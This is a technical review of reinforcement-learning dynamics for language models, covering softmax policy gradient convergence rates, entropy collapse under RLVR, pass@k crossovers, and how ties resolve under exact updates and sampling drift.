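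The same thing happens in reverse when the better option starts rare. Integrating the plain equation from x₀ to x₁ gives a time of

(1/2Δ) [G(x₁) − G(x₀)], where G(x) = 2 ln(x/(1 − x)) + 1/(1 − x) − 1/x.

For x₀ = 0.001 and x₁ = 0.5 this is 506/Δ. The replicator equation takes ln(999)/Δ, or 6.9/Δ.

| Better option's share | Replicator equation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.3/Δ | 452/Δ |
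| 0.01 to 0.5 | 4.6/Δ | 54/Δ |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 4.6/Δ | 54/Δ |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 2.3/Δ | 452/Δ |
| 0.999 to 0.9999 | 2.3/Δ | 4,502/Δ |

As the better option's probability rises from 0.001 to one half, nearly nine-tenths of the time passes before it reaches 1%. Mean reward barely moves during this period, so someone watching the training curve could easily conclude that learning had finished. A larger constant learning rate divides all the times in a column by the same number, but the tail still decays as 1/t rather than exponentially.

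Much of the natural gradient's advantage comes from knowing the exact reward of every option, including options the policy almost never chooses. The factor p_i in the plain gradient corresponds to how often a learner would draw option i, so a learner working from samples can't simply divide it out.

### Why the plain gradient still gets there

Mean reward is linear in the shares but not concave in the logits, so a general gradient method could in principle get stuck at a point that isn't the best, which would be worse than slow progress. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proved that the plain softmax gradient with exact updates eventually reaches the best mean reward, but gave no rate. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved a convergence rate in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*.

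Their proof starts from a lower bound on the slope. If option b is the only best one, then

length of the gradient ≥ p_b (r* − V).

The gradient can therefore be small only if the policy is already nearly optimal or the best option is very rare. Mei and colleagues give an example of the second case, with three options whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4. The best option has a share of 2ε, where ε is tiny. The shortfall in expected reward is more than one half, but the gradient's length is at most 3ε.

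For rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 2/5, each step raises mean reward by at least one fifth of the gradient's squared length. Let c be the smallest share that the best option has had so far. A shortfall of δ then shrinks by at least c²δ²/5 in a single step. A quantity that loses an amount proportional to its own square decays like 1/t, and after t steps

r* − V ≤ 5/(c² t).

This bound is useful only if c stays away from zero. The earlier convergence result guarantees that it does, because a share that is always positive and eventually approaches 1 must have a positive minimum. From a uniform start over n options, the best option's share never falls below 1/n, so the bound becomes 5n²/t. That is 80/t for 4 options, but for 1,000 options it is 5,000,000/t, which is uninformative until step five million.

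Mei and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order 1/t, so the plain gradient cannot converge exponentially. They assume a single best option for simplicity, and note that removing this assumption takes only a little extra work.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a different proof of concentration in continuous time and treats ties explicitly. The proof tracks v_i = exp(−θ_i), which is large when an option's logit is low. The difference between two options' values of v changes at a rate proportional to their reward gap, and the paper shows that this change accumulates without limit. A worse option's v therefore grows to infinity while a best option's v never rises, so the worse option's share goes to zero.

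Convergence can be far slower when decisions span many steps. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, describes problems on which the plain softmax gradient takes exponential time or longer just to bring the shortfall below a constant. The obstacle is again that the best action has a probability close to zero. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) credits a 2021 paper by Li and colleagues with showing that the constants in the 1/t rate can grow exponentially with the number of states and the length of the horizon. Training that is guaranteed to converge eventually may therefore take too long to finish in practice.

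### Whether the early leader wins

Sinha and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the plain gradient. They show that the logarithm of the ratio between two options' shares changes at the rate

p_i (r_i − V) − p_j (r_j − V),

which is correct. They then argue that the option with the largest product of share and advantage pulls ahead, that its growing share makes the product larger still, and that the initial products therefore determine which outcome wins.

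The four-option example contradicts this. The initial products are 0.028 for A, 0.084 for B and 0.108 for C, so C should win. Its share rises to 0.52 but then falls towards zero.

In a harder example, Mei and colleagues use rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 to illustrate good and bad starting points. Their bad start gives these options shares of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so the mean reward is 0.149. Multiplying each option's share by its reward minus the mean gives 0.0085 for the best option and 0.038 for the second-best, which is more than four times as large.

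Under the plain gradient equations, the second-best option's probability climbs from this start to above 99%, while the best option's falls below 0.4%. The best option overtakes it only at a time of about 3,000, or about 7,600 steps at a learning rate of 2/5, and then quickly becomes dominant. Under the replicator equation, the best option would overtake the second-best at time 16.

The leading second-best option's advantage shrinks as its share grows, so it is a mistake to treat that advantage as constant. As its share approaches 1, mean reward approaches 0.9 and its advantage approaches zero, while the best option still has an advantage of about 0.1. The best option's share times its advantage is small, but it eventually exceeds the same product for the leader, and from then on the best option gains on the leader. With exact gradients and unequal rewards, probability concentrates on the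 options with the highest reward from any start that gives every option some probability. A head start affects the outcome only among options that tie for the highest reward.

The claim does describe some finite training runs well. After 2,000 steps, the three-option example looks as if it has collapsed permanently onto the second-best option. A head start can also have a permanent effect when outcomes are tied, which is the case that motivates much of Sinha and colleagues' paper.

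A second difficulty is the claim in the paper's abstract that the log-ratio evolves linearly in the reward difference, whatever the optimisation algorithm. This is true of the natural gradient, but the equation in the body of the paper is for the plain gradient, where the change in the log-ratio also depends on the shares. When two options have equal rewards, which is the case the paper emphasises, the natural gradient leaves their ratio unchanged, while the plain gradient can make it grow.

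### Selection between two response policies

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which the options are whole ways of responding. They trained Gemma 3 1B Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a mixture of transcripts from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Each multiple-choice question was labelled A or B, and the same questions appeared under both labels. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model introduced itself as Alice or Bob with roughly equal probability.

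Reinforcement learning then used only questions labelled A, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Alice's average reward was her accuracy, while Bob's was 0 because he refused. The probability of responding as Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on questions labelled B. The model had stopped expressing the policy that answered questions labelled B, but it had not lost the knowledge, since the same questions appeared under both labels.

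Doubling Alice's share of responses should roughly double accuracy on questions labelled A, but it rose only from 0.40 to 0.63. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to measuring accuracy at temperature zero, where the model always produces its most likely next word. This magnifies small imbalances in the original mixture. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, where the model samples from its actual probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

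The result matches the prediction that the higher-reward option takes over, but it is an easy case. Both characters started with about half the probability and the reward gap was large, so the plain gradient had no plateau to cross. The model also shares parameters across its responses, whereas in the theory each option has its own logit. Selection also occurred in a larger, 27-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other.

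It also occurred when the characters could be told apart only by the language they reasoned in. One policy reasoned in English and answered questions labelled A, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered questions labelled B. Training on the B questions raised the share of Chinese reasoning on the A questions from 40% to 95%, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Accuracy on the A questions fell from 55% to 11%.

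## Entropy loss: its rate, its limit and its cost

The replicator equation also gives the rate at which a policy gains or loses entropy. As a policy shifts probability towards the best options, its entropy can rise before it falls. Entropy loss is a practical concern in language models because a model with less varied answers may solve fewer problems when it gets many attempts.

### The rate of change

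Differentiating H = −Σ p_i log p_i gives −Σ (dp_i/dt)(log p_i + 1). The 1 drops out because the changes in the shares add up to zero. Substituting the replicator equation, dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − V), gives

dH/dt = −Σ p_i (r_i − V) log p_i = −Cov(reward, log share).

The covariance weights each option by its current share. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, meaning that more likely options tend to have higher rewards, and rises when it is negative. In the four-option example, the most likely option, D, has the lowest reward, so entropy initially rises at 0.221 nats per unit of accumulated learning τ.

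Along the exponential tilt, log p_i(τ) equals log p_i(0) + τ r_i minus a term that is the same for every option. The identity then splits into two parts:

dH/dτ = −Cov(reward, log starting share) − τ Var(reward).

Liu states this as a lemma in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, a single-author preprint from October 2026. The first part depends on which options were likely at the start, and the second can only lower entropy.

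| τ | Mean reward | Entropy | Part from starting shares | Part from reward variance | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.440 | 1.14 | +0.221 | 0 | +0.221 |
| 1 | 0.630 | 1.27 | +0.208 | −0.171 | +0.037 |
| 5 | 0.919 | 1.06 | +0.055 | −0.091 | −0.036 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.67 | +0.005 | −0.021 | −0.016 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy peaks at τ = 1.25 and returns to its starting value at about τ = 3.4, by which time mean reward has risen from 0.44 to 0.87.

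From a uniform start, the log starting shares are all equal, so the first part is always zero and entropy never rises. From any other start, entropy rises at first exactly when reward and log starting share have a negative covariance, which roughly means that options with higher rewards start with smaller shares.

The limit is the entropy left inside the best set. Under the tilt, A and B keep their starting proportions, so the limit is 0.56 nats. Entropy falls to zero only if the best set has one member. A thousand tied answers that start equally likely would keep 6.9 nats. In the example, the plain softmax gradient leaves less entropy than the tilt because it widens B's lead over A.

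### Entropy and accuracy in language models

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how entropy and accuracy change together during RLVR. They defined entropy as the model's average uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word). They trained 11 open base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used four algorithms, including GRPO, and by default applied no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

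Entropy dropped sharply at the start of training and then kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. A curve with only two constants fitted the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

Since exp(H) is the effective number of equally likely options, accuracy in this formula rises linearly as that number falls. It reaches b − a when entropy reaches zero, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on performance. They also fitted the constants for Qwen2.5 models using only the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200, with a typical error in final accuracy of 0.5 percentage points on mathematics and 1.9 on programming. Three algorithms gave the same curve for the 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the constants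 depend on the model and its training data rather than on the algorithm.

The covariance identity helps explain the fall. For the plain softmax gradient, Cui and colleagues derive a version in which each option's advantage is multiplied by its share:

dH/dt = −Cov(log share, share × advantage).

In a Qwen2.5-7B training run that treated each complete answer as one option, this covariance stayed positive throughout, and entropy fell faster when the covariance was larger. It was also larger on easy questions, where the model's most probable answers were more often correct.

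The effect was very uneven across tokens. In the first training step, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 3.1 over the top 0.2%. Those few tokens contributed about twice the net total, and the rest offset about half of that contribution.

### A derivation of the curve

Liu shows that the exponential tilt can produce a curve of this shape. Suppose there are many solution strategies, all equally likely at the start. Let g be a strategy's reward gap, and let the density of strategies near g = 0 be proportional to g^(κ−1). At κ = 1 the gaps are evenly spread near zero. Near-optimal strategies are scarce at κ = 2 and plentiful at κ = 0.5.

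The tilt multiplies the weight of a strategy with gap g by exp(−τg), so after a while the gaps follow a distribution proportional to

g^(κ−1) exp(−τg).

This is a gamma distribution with mean κ/τ, which is the shortfall from the best reward b. The strategies that keep substantial probability are those with gaps up to about 1/τ. Their number shrinks in proportion to τ^(−κ), so entropy equals a constant minus κ log τ. Eliminating τ gives

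b − R = a exp(H/κ).

At κ = 1 this is the curve Cui and colleagues fitted. For other values the exponent differs. Doubling τ always halves the shortfall, but it lowers entropy by 0.35 nats at κ = 0.5, 0.69 nats at κ = 1 and 1.39 nats at κ = 2. Liu checked the formula in simulations at these three values of κ, and the slopes matched the predictions to within 2.6%. The simulations confirm the algebra, but they don't show that strategies in a language model have this distribution of rewards.

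The derivation also doesn't support the ceiling of b − a. It holds only in a middle period of training, after the tilt has moved well away from the start but before the finite number of strategies matters. The formula gives b − a at zero entropy, which is outside that range. With finitely many strategies, mean reward keeps rising to b, while entropy levels off at whatever remains among the best strategies. Real training runs may still level off near b − a, but the tilt doesn't imply that they must.

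Cui and colleagues caution that their pattern may not be universal, since other researchers have found different entropy patterns with other starting models or with training data from another policy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable entropy bonus that kept entropy near its starting value of 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and ended higher than in an otherwise similar run whose entropy collapsed. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to +0.63 for following instructions.

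Entropy can also fall without any gain in accuracy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model that had trained for 5.8 passes over a set of example answers before reinforcement learning began. Between steps 50 and 200, its token entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 nats, and its accuracy fell from 0.085 to 0.020. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten fell from 0.527 to 0.176. The paper points out that GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of sampled answers. The learning signal disappears when all the answers in a group receive the same reward.

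The course of entropy during training may also be more informative than its final level. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that runs with higher entropy over the whole of training tended to reach higher test accuracy, but differences only in the last few steps had little effect.

### Clipping and random rewards

The covariance identity describes small, exact updates. Training often departs from these because GRPO and related algorithms can reuse a batch of answers for several updates. They use clipping to keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch. In a typical setting, a rewarded token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a penalised token stops once its probability drops below 0.8 times its old value.

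The upper limit is tighter in absolute terms for rare tokens. A token with probability 0.50 can gain 0.10 before clipping applies, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) explains that rewarding likely tokens or penalising unlikely ones lowers entropy, while rewarding unlikely tokens or penalising likely ones tends to raise it. The upper limit therefore restricts updates that reward unlikely tokens, which are among those that would raise entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that a higher upper limit preserves more of these updates.

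Jin and colleagues found that raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 prevented entropy collapse and increased entropy. Lowering the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 made the collapse worse, because it let the probability of unlikely tokens fall further.

Even rounding can reduce entropy. Petrenko and colleagues show that common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before it compares new and old values. The rounding errors go in both directions, but converting the logarithms back into a ratio biases the ratio upward. Rewarded tokens therefore reach the upper limit too early and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy.

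Random rewards test the covariance formula more strictly. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards of 0 or 1, chosen at random with equal probability. These rewards are uncorrelated with the model's probabilities, so the formula predicts that entropy should stay constant on average. Instead, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, although clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

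The formula fails partly because it keeps only the effects proportional to the learning rate η. With random rewards these average out to zero, which leaves effects proportional to η². In a policy with two options, if one has share β, its log-odds are log(β/(1 − β)), and plotting entropy against the log-odds gives a bell-shaped curve. Random rewards push the log-odds up or down with equal probability. On average, this lowers entropy near the centre, where the curve bends downwards, and raises it in the tails, where the curve bends upwards. Chen and colleagues derive the points where the bend changes direction, β = 0.176 and β = 0.824. Without clipping, random rewards therefore tend to sharpen balanced policies and flatten lopsided ones. Clipping adds a further effect that lowers entropy.

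Accuracy didn't follow entropy in these experiments. It often improved in runs without clipping, where entropy rose, and sometimes declined in runs with clipping. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no fixed causal relationship.

Shared parameters are another limitation, because a step that makes one token more likely can change the probabilities of others in ways that the softmax alone would not. Petrenko and colleagues derive a general formula that includes these interactions. It reduces to a simple relationship between advantage and log-probability only if the gradients of different tokens don't overlap.

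### Entropy over tokens and over strategies

Most training runs measure entropy over tokens, but a model can vary its wording while always using the same method. Suppose it has two strategies for a problem, one with 2 equally likely wordings and the other with 100, with no wording in common. Total entropy is the entropy over strategies plus the average entropy of the wording within each strategy. When the strategies are equally likely, strategy entropy is 0.69 nats and total entropy is 3.34. If training raises the share of the second strategy to 0.95, strategy entropy falls to 0.20 but total entropy rises to 4.61.

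Liu reports a similar simulated case, in which token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27 while strategy entropy fell from 2.77 to 2.14. The effective number of strategies fell from about 16 to 8.5, even though token entropy, the usual measure, suggested growing diversity. This also weakens the link between the derived curve and the fitted one, because Liu's formula describes strategy entropy, while Cui and colleagues measured token entropy. The formula can explain their measurements only where the two entropies move together.

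Image generators show the same mismatch more starkly. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that build an image in many small steps, adding a preset amount of random noise at each one. Training changes the centre of each step but not the amount of noise, so the entropy per step cannot change. The finished images still became much more alike.

Entropy over strategies also depends on whether it is measured for each question or for all questions together. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses the standard identity

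H(strategy) = H(strategy given the question) + I(strategy; question),

where I measures how much the question reveals about the strategy. A model that faces ten equally common types of question, and always uses a different single strategy for each, has an entropy of log 10 = 2.30 nats overall but zero on any particular question.

### The cost in coverage

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its benchmark score is the average over questions. Losing variety among correct answers does not by itself lower pass@k, since a model that always gives the same correct answer has a pass@k of 1. The average can fall only if p falls on at least one question.

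With exact updates and a separate policy for each question, a loss at large k would never happen, because the probability of success on each question would equal its mean reward, which cannot fall. As Liu notes, such a loss therefore requires questions that share strategies, although random sampling during training can also cause temporary losses.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported such losses across several model families in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after RLVR. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In one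 run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model that gets hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions on one benchmark. The base model answered 25 of these questions, and 24 of them had at least one valid chain of reasoning.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that many apparent crossovers are statistically weak. Estimates at neighbouring values of k use the same sampled answers, so separate error bars are not enough to establish that two curves really cross. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at the usual limits on answer length. Only one model met his criterion for a crossover, and only narrowly. None met it after he corrected for the number of tests.

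Length limits were a further problem because base models write longer answers. One base model hit an 8,000-token limit in 30.6% of its answers, against 12.2% for its trained version. With a 32,000-token limit and 1,060 new problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed crossovers between k = 11 and about k = 60. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the data did not support a loss up to k = 128. In separate controlled runs, all four GRPO versions of one small base model fell behind it at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. Crossovers therefore occur in some models, but the evidence does not show that they occur in all.

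Yang also traced the loss at large k to the 2% to 3% of questions that the base model could sometimes solve but the trained model never did, usually because it kept repeating a single wrong answer. On average, RLVR still improved performance on hard questions. Training can affect questions of the same initial difficulty differently. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all.

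### When a higher pass@1 must have a price

Liu's theorem may explain this through strategies that apply to many questions. Let w_j be the share of strategy j and q_xj the probability that it solves question x. The model then solves question x with probability Σ_j w_j q_xj. A strategy's reward is its average success rate over all questions, and training shifts the shares towards strategies with higher rewards.

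The main assumption is exclusive specialisation, which means that every strategy can solve some questions that no other strategy can. Because the strategies' shares add up to 1, any change in the policy, including one that raises pass@1, lowers the share of at least one strategy and so reduces success on the questions that only that strategy can solve.

For example, suppose strategy 1 always solves 80% of the questions and strategy 2 always solves the other 20%, with no overlap, so their rewards are 0.8 and 0.2. Their shares start at 0.60 and 0.40. The table shows pass@k over all the questions as training increases strategy 1's share.

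| Attempts per question (k) | Start: shares 0.60 and 0.40 | τ = 5: shares 0.968 and 0.032 | τ = 12: shares 0.9995 and 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

After moderate training, 64 attempts still recover most of the questions that strategy 2 can solve. By τ = 12 they recover almost none. Strategy 2's share is still positive, but too small to matter at any realistic number of attempts.

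Liu also gives an exact condition that doesn't require exclusivity. A gain without any loss is impossible if and only if the questions can be given positive weights that make the weighted total success the same for all strategies. With such weights, every policy also has that same total, so a rise on one question requires a fall on another. In the example, giving equal weight to one question of each type is enough.

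It might seem sufficient for each strategy to be the best on some question, but Liu gives a counterexample:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Question 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Question 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each strategy beats the other two on one question. From equal shares, the tilt moves all the probability to strategy 3. Success rises on every question, from 0.953 to 0.96 on the first two and from 0.667 to 1 on the third. Strategy 3 can replace both specialists because it does almost as well as they do on their own questions. A gain without loss is also possible if one strategy is at least as good as every other on all questions and better on some.

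Strict exclusivity is unrealistic, and Liu proves a version that doesn't require the other strategies' success probabilities to be zero. Each of the M strategies must have a question that it solves with probability at least d and that every other strategy solves with probability at most ε, where (M − 1)ε < d/2. For five strategies and d = 0.8, ε must be below 0.1.

Losses on individual questions produce a crossover in the average only if they include the hardest questions, which account for almost all the remaining failures at large k. Liu's second assumption, fine coverage, is that only strategies with below-average reward can solve the questions that were hardest at the start. These strategies all lose share under the tilt, so the hardest questions become even harder, and the base model does better on average once k is large enough.

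The example meets this condition, but a small change removes the crossover. Suppose strategy 1 could also solve the minority questions 65% of the time. As training moves all the probability to strategy 1, success on those questions falls from 0.79 to 0.65, while success on the others rises from 0.60 to 1. The lowest success rate on any question is then 0.65, up from 0.60 before training, and the trained model stays ahead of the initial one at every k.

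The preprint is inconsistent in places. For simulated cases without fine coverage, the main text reports no crossovers in 400 trials, but the appendix reports them in 15% of cases. The appendix also assumes that every strategy has some chance of solving every question, which contradicts exclusive specialisation. The short proof above doesn't need this assumption, which would make fine coverage impossible because every strategy would then need a below-average reward. The crossover theorem therefore requires some strategies to have exactly zero chance of solving some questions, a condition that a language model can meet only approximately.

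Preserving success on every question limits the gain in pass@1. In the two-strategy example, if each question must keep at least half of its starting success rate, strategy 2 must keep a share of at least 0.20, and pass@1 can reach only 0.68 instead of 0.80. If the success rate may not fall on any question, pass@1 stays at 0.56.

For evidence from a real language model, the preprint relies on Zhou's published results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On Omni-MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the trained model led the base model by 0.149 at k = 1 and by 0.030 at k = 64, but trailed it by 0.008 at k = 256. By Yang's standard, a difference this small needs a paired test before it counts as a crossover. On MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, no crossover appeared up to k = 256.

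Liu's broader claim, that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", also depends on keeping the success probabilities q_xj fixed. In this model, training can only move probability between existing strategies, not improve a strategy or combine two into a better one. The theorem therefore can't show whether real training does either.

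## Ties and sampling noise: how one of several equally good options takes over

When several options tie for the highest reward, which of them survive depends on the update rule and on chance. Some rules keep every tied option indefinitely, while others leave only one. Random sampling can also leave only one option, which isn't always one of the best.

### Ties under exact updates

Under multiplicative weights and the replicator equation, tied options keep their starting ratio, so in the four-option example B stays three times as likely as A and neither ever takes all the probability.

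The plain softmax gradient behaves differently because it moves each logit θ_i at the rate p_i(r_i − V), which is larger for the more likely of two tied options. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the larger option's lead keeps growing, a result they believe to be new. Their variable v_i = exp(−θ_i) also shows where the growth ends. Write Z for the sum of exp(θ_j) over all options, so that p_i = 1/(v_i Z). Then

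dv_i/dt = −v_i p_i (r_i − V) = −(r_i − V)/Z.

The right-hand side is the same for A and B, so v_A − v_B never changes. The product of all the v's is also constant, because the logit speeds add up to zero, which keeps the sum of the logits fixed.

If the logits start as the logarithms of the shares, the four v's start at 20, 6.67, 3.33 and 2. The conserved difference is 13.33 and the conserved product is 889. As the shares of C and D approach zero, v_C and v_D grow without limit, so v_A × v_B must shrink to zero. But v_A can't fall below 13.33, so v_B must go to zero. The ratio of A's share to B's is v_B/v_A, which also goes to zero, so B's share approaches 1.

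The same two constants give the speed. Late in training B holds nearly all the probability, so V is close to 1 and 1/Z is close to v_B. Let s be the running total of v_B over time. Then v_C ≈ 0.2s and v_D ≈ s, and the conserved product gives

v_B ≈ 889 / (13.33 × 0.2s × s) = 333/s².

Since s itself grows at the rate v_B, s³ ≈ 1,000t. Hence v_B ≈ 3.33 t^(−2/3), and

p_A/p_B ≈ 0.25 t^(−2/3).

| Time | A | B | C | D | B's share ÷ A's |
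|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.953 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 0.0026 | 0.995 | 0.0019 | 0.0003 | 390 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000025 | 0.99997 | 0.000002 | 0.0000003 | 40,000 |

A disappears more slowly than the worse options. C's share falls like 1/t, and A's share overtakes it at about t = 430. With m worse options, the ratio of the smaller tied option's share to the larger's falls like t^(−m/(m+1)), so the exponent is −1/2 with one worse option and close to −1 with many. If more than two options tie, the one with the largest starting share takes over. Two tied options that start with exactly equal shares stay equal, but any small disturbance breaks the balance.

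This partly supports Sinha and colleagues, who argue that a small lead among equally rewarded outcomes reinforces itself until one outcome has all the probability. Under exact plain gradients, one tied option does end up with all of it, but the ratio between tied options' shares grows as a power of time, not exponentially as they describe. In their equation, the logarithm of B's share over A's grows at the rate (p_B − p_A)(1 − V) when the two are tied. The first factor approaches 1, but the second shrinks as C and D disappear, and in the example the product falls to about 0.67/t.

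The feedback also requires a worse option. If every option has the same reward, V equals that reward, every advantage is zero and the shares don't change. Any collapse must then come from sampling noise or something else outside the exact equation.

### STaR, GRPO and DPO

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compare three methods of training language models and predict a different outcome for ties under each. STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner) samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and rewards each by how far its score is above or below the group's average. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

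Their model treats each complete answer as an option and gives it a score, which replaces reward in the replicator equation. For two correct answers a and b, the logarithm of p_a/p_b changes at a rate equal to a's score minus b's. In the table, ρ is the total probability of correct answers and g is a decreasing function.

| Method | Difference between the scores of a and b | Outcome in the model |
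|---|---|---|
| STaR | (p_a − p_b)/ρ | The more likely answer takes over |
| GRPO | 0 | The ratio stays where it started |
| DPO | g(log p_a) − g(log p_b) | The two become equally likely |

**STaR.** The result for STaR depends on a simplification. Their score for a correct answer rises with its frequency among the correct answers, and this effect continues even when the model is always right. Consider instead the procedure they simulate, which samples until it finds a correct answer and then takes one gradient step towards it. For separate logits, the average step is the plain softmax gradient of accuracy, divided by accuracy. The log-ratio then changes at

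(p_a − p_b)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The extra factor 1 − ρ makes little difference when most answers are wrong, but at 90% accuracy it cuts the speed to a tenth. Dividing by accuracy changes the timing but not the path, so the more likely answer still takes over, with the same power-law tail as above.

In their analysis of GRPO, every correct answer gets the same score, whatever the group size. A larger group can change how strongly the method favours correct answers over wrong ones, but it doesn't change the probabilities of correct answers relative to each other. This neutrality depends on the replicator equation. With ordinary gradient steps on separate logits, the factor p_i reappears, and the leading correct answer gains on the other correct answers as long as some answers are wrong. This is why GRPO looks neutral in this paper and self-reinforcing in the one by Sinha and colleagues.

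In the analysis of DPO, which measures every answer against one common reference value, a rare preferred answer gets a stronger push than a common one, so preferred answers become equally likely. Actual DPO compares each answer's probability with the probability that a reference model gave to that same answer. If training starts from the reference model, this comparison is initially the same for all preferred answers, and the pressure towards equality disappears.

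Even if every answer had the same probability, the strategies behind them would not necessarily be equally probable. A strategy that can be written out in three ways would get three shares of the probability, while one that can be written out in two ways would get two.

### Drift: what sampling does to a tie

Real training estimates rewards from a batch of sampled answers. The Wright-Fisher model from population genetics is a simple description of what such sampling does to a tie. At each step, the next policy is the observed frequencies of B options drawn at random from the current one. No option has an advantage, so each option's expected share stays the same, but its actual share fluctuates from step to step.

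An option that doesn't appear in one batch has a share of zero from then on. The policy therefore eventually reaches a corner of the simplex, where one option has all the probability. Each corner is an absorbing state, meaning that the process cannot leave it.

The loss of diversity has an exact average rate. Let D = 1 − Σ p_i² be the chance that two independent draws give different options. Sampling adds p_i(1 − p_i)/B to the expected value of p_i², so

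expected D after one step = (1 − 1/B) × D.

With 16 draws per step, expected diversity halves about every 11 steps. With 64 draws it halves every 44.

An option's chance of winning equals its starting share, because its expected share never changes and its final share is either 1 or 0. If only A and B are left, with shares of 0.25 and 0.75, A wins one time in four, whereas under the exact plain gradient it never wins.

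Training normally moves the policy only part of the way towards the batch frequencies. If it moves a fraction η of the distance, the random change in a share is η times as large and its variance η² times as large. Expected diversity then shrinks by a factor of 1 − η²/B per step. With 16 draws, diversity takes about 1,100 steps to halve at η = 0.1, compared with 11 at η = 1. Reducing the learning rate tenfold makes learning ten times slower but drift a hundred times slower, so with a small enough learning rate, selection removes the worse options long before drift much changes the shares of the tied ones.

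GRPO also slows drift, because a group in which every answer is correct gives no learning signal. The relative probabilities of tied answers can therefore drift only through groups that also contain a wrong answer, and at 99% accuracy only about 8% of groups of eight do. Wright–Fisher sampling, by contrast, keeps changing the shares even when every option is equally good.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated STaR, GRPO and DPO on 12 invented answers, eight of which were correct and belonged to three strategies. They ran 5,000 steps with five random seeds. STaR collapsed onto one answer almost at once, while DPO soon spread probability evenly over the strategies. GRPO drifted slowly. They counted a run as having reached fixation when one answer held at least 75% of the probability and its strategy at least 90%. With batches of 16, the median GRPO run reached fixation after about 4,700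 steps. With batches of 64, none did within the 5,000 steps.

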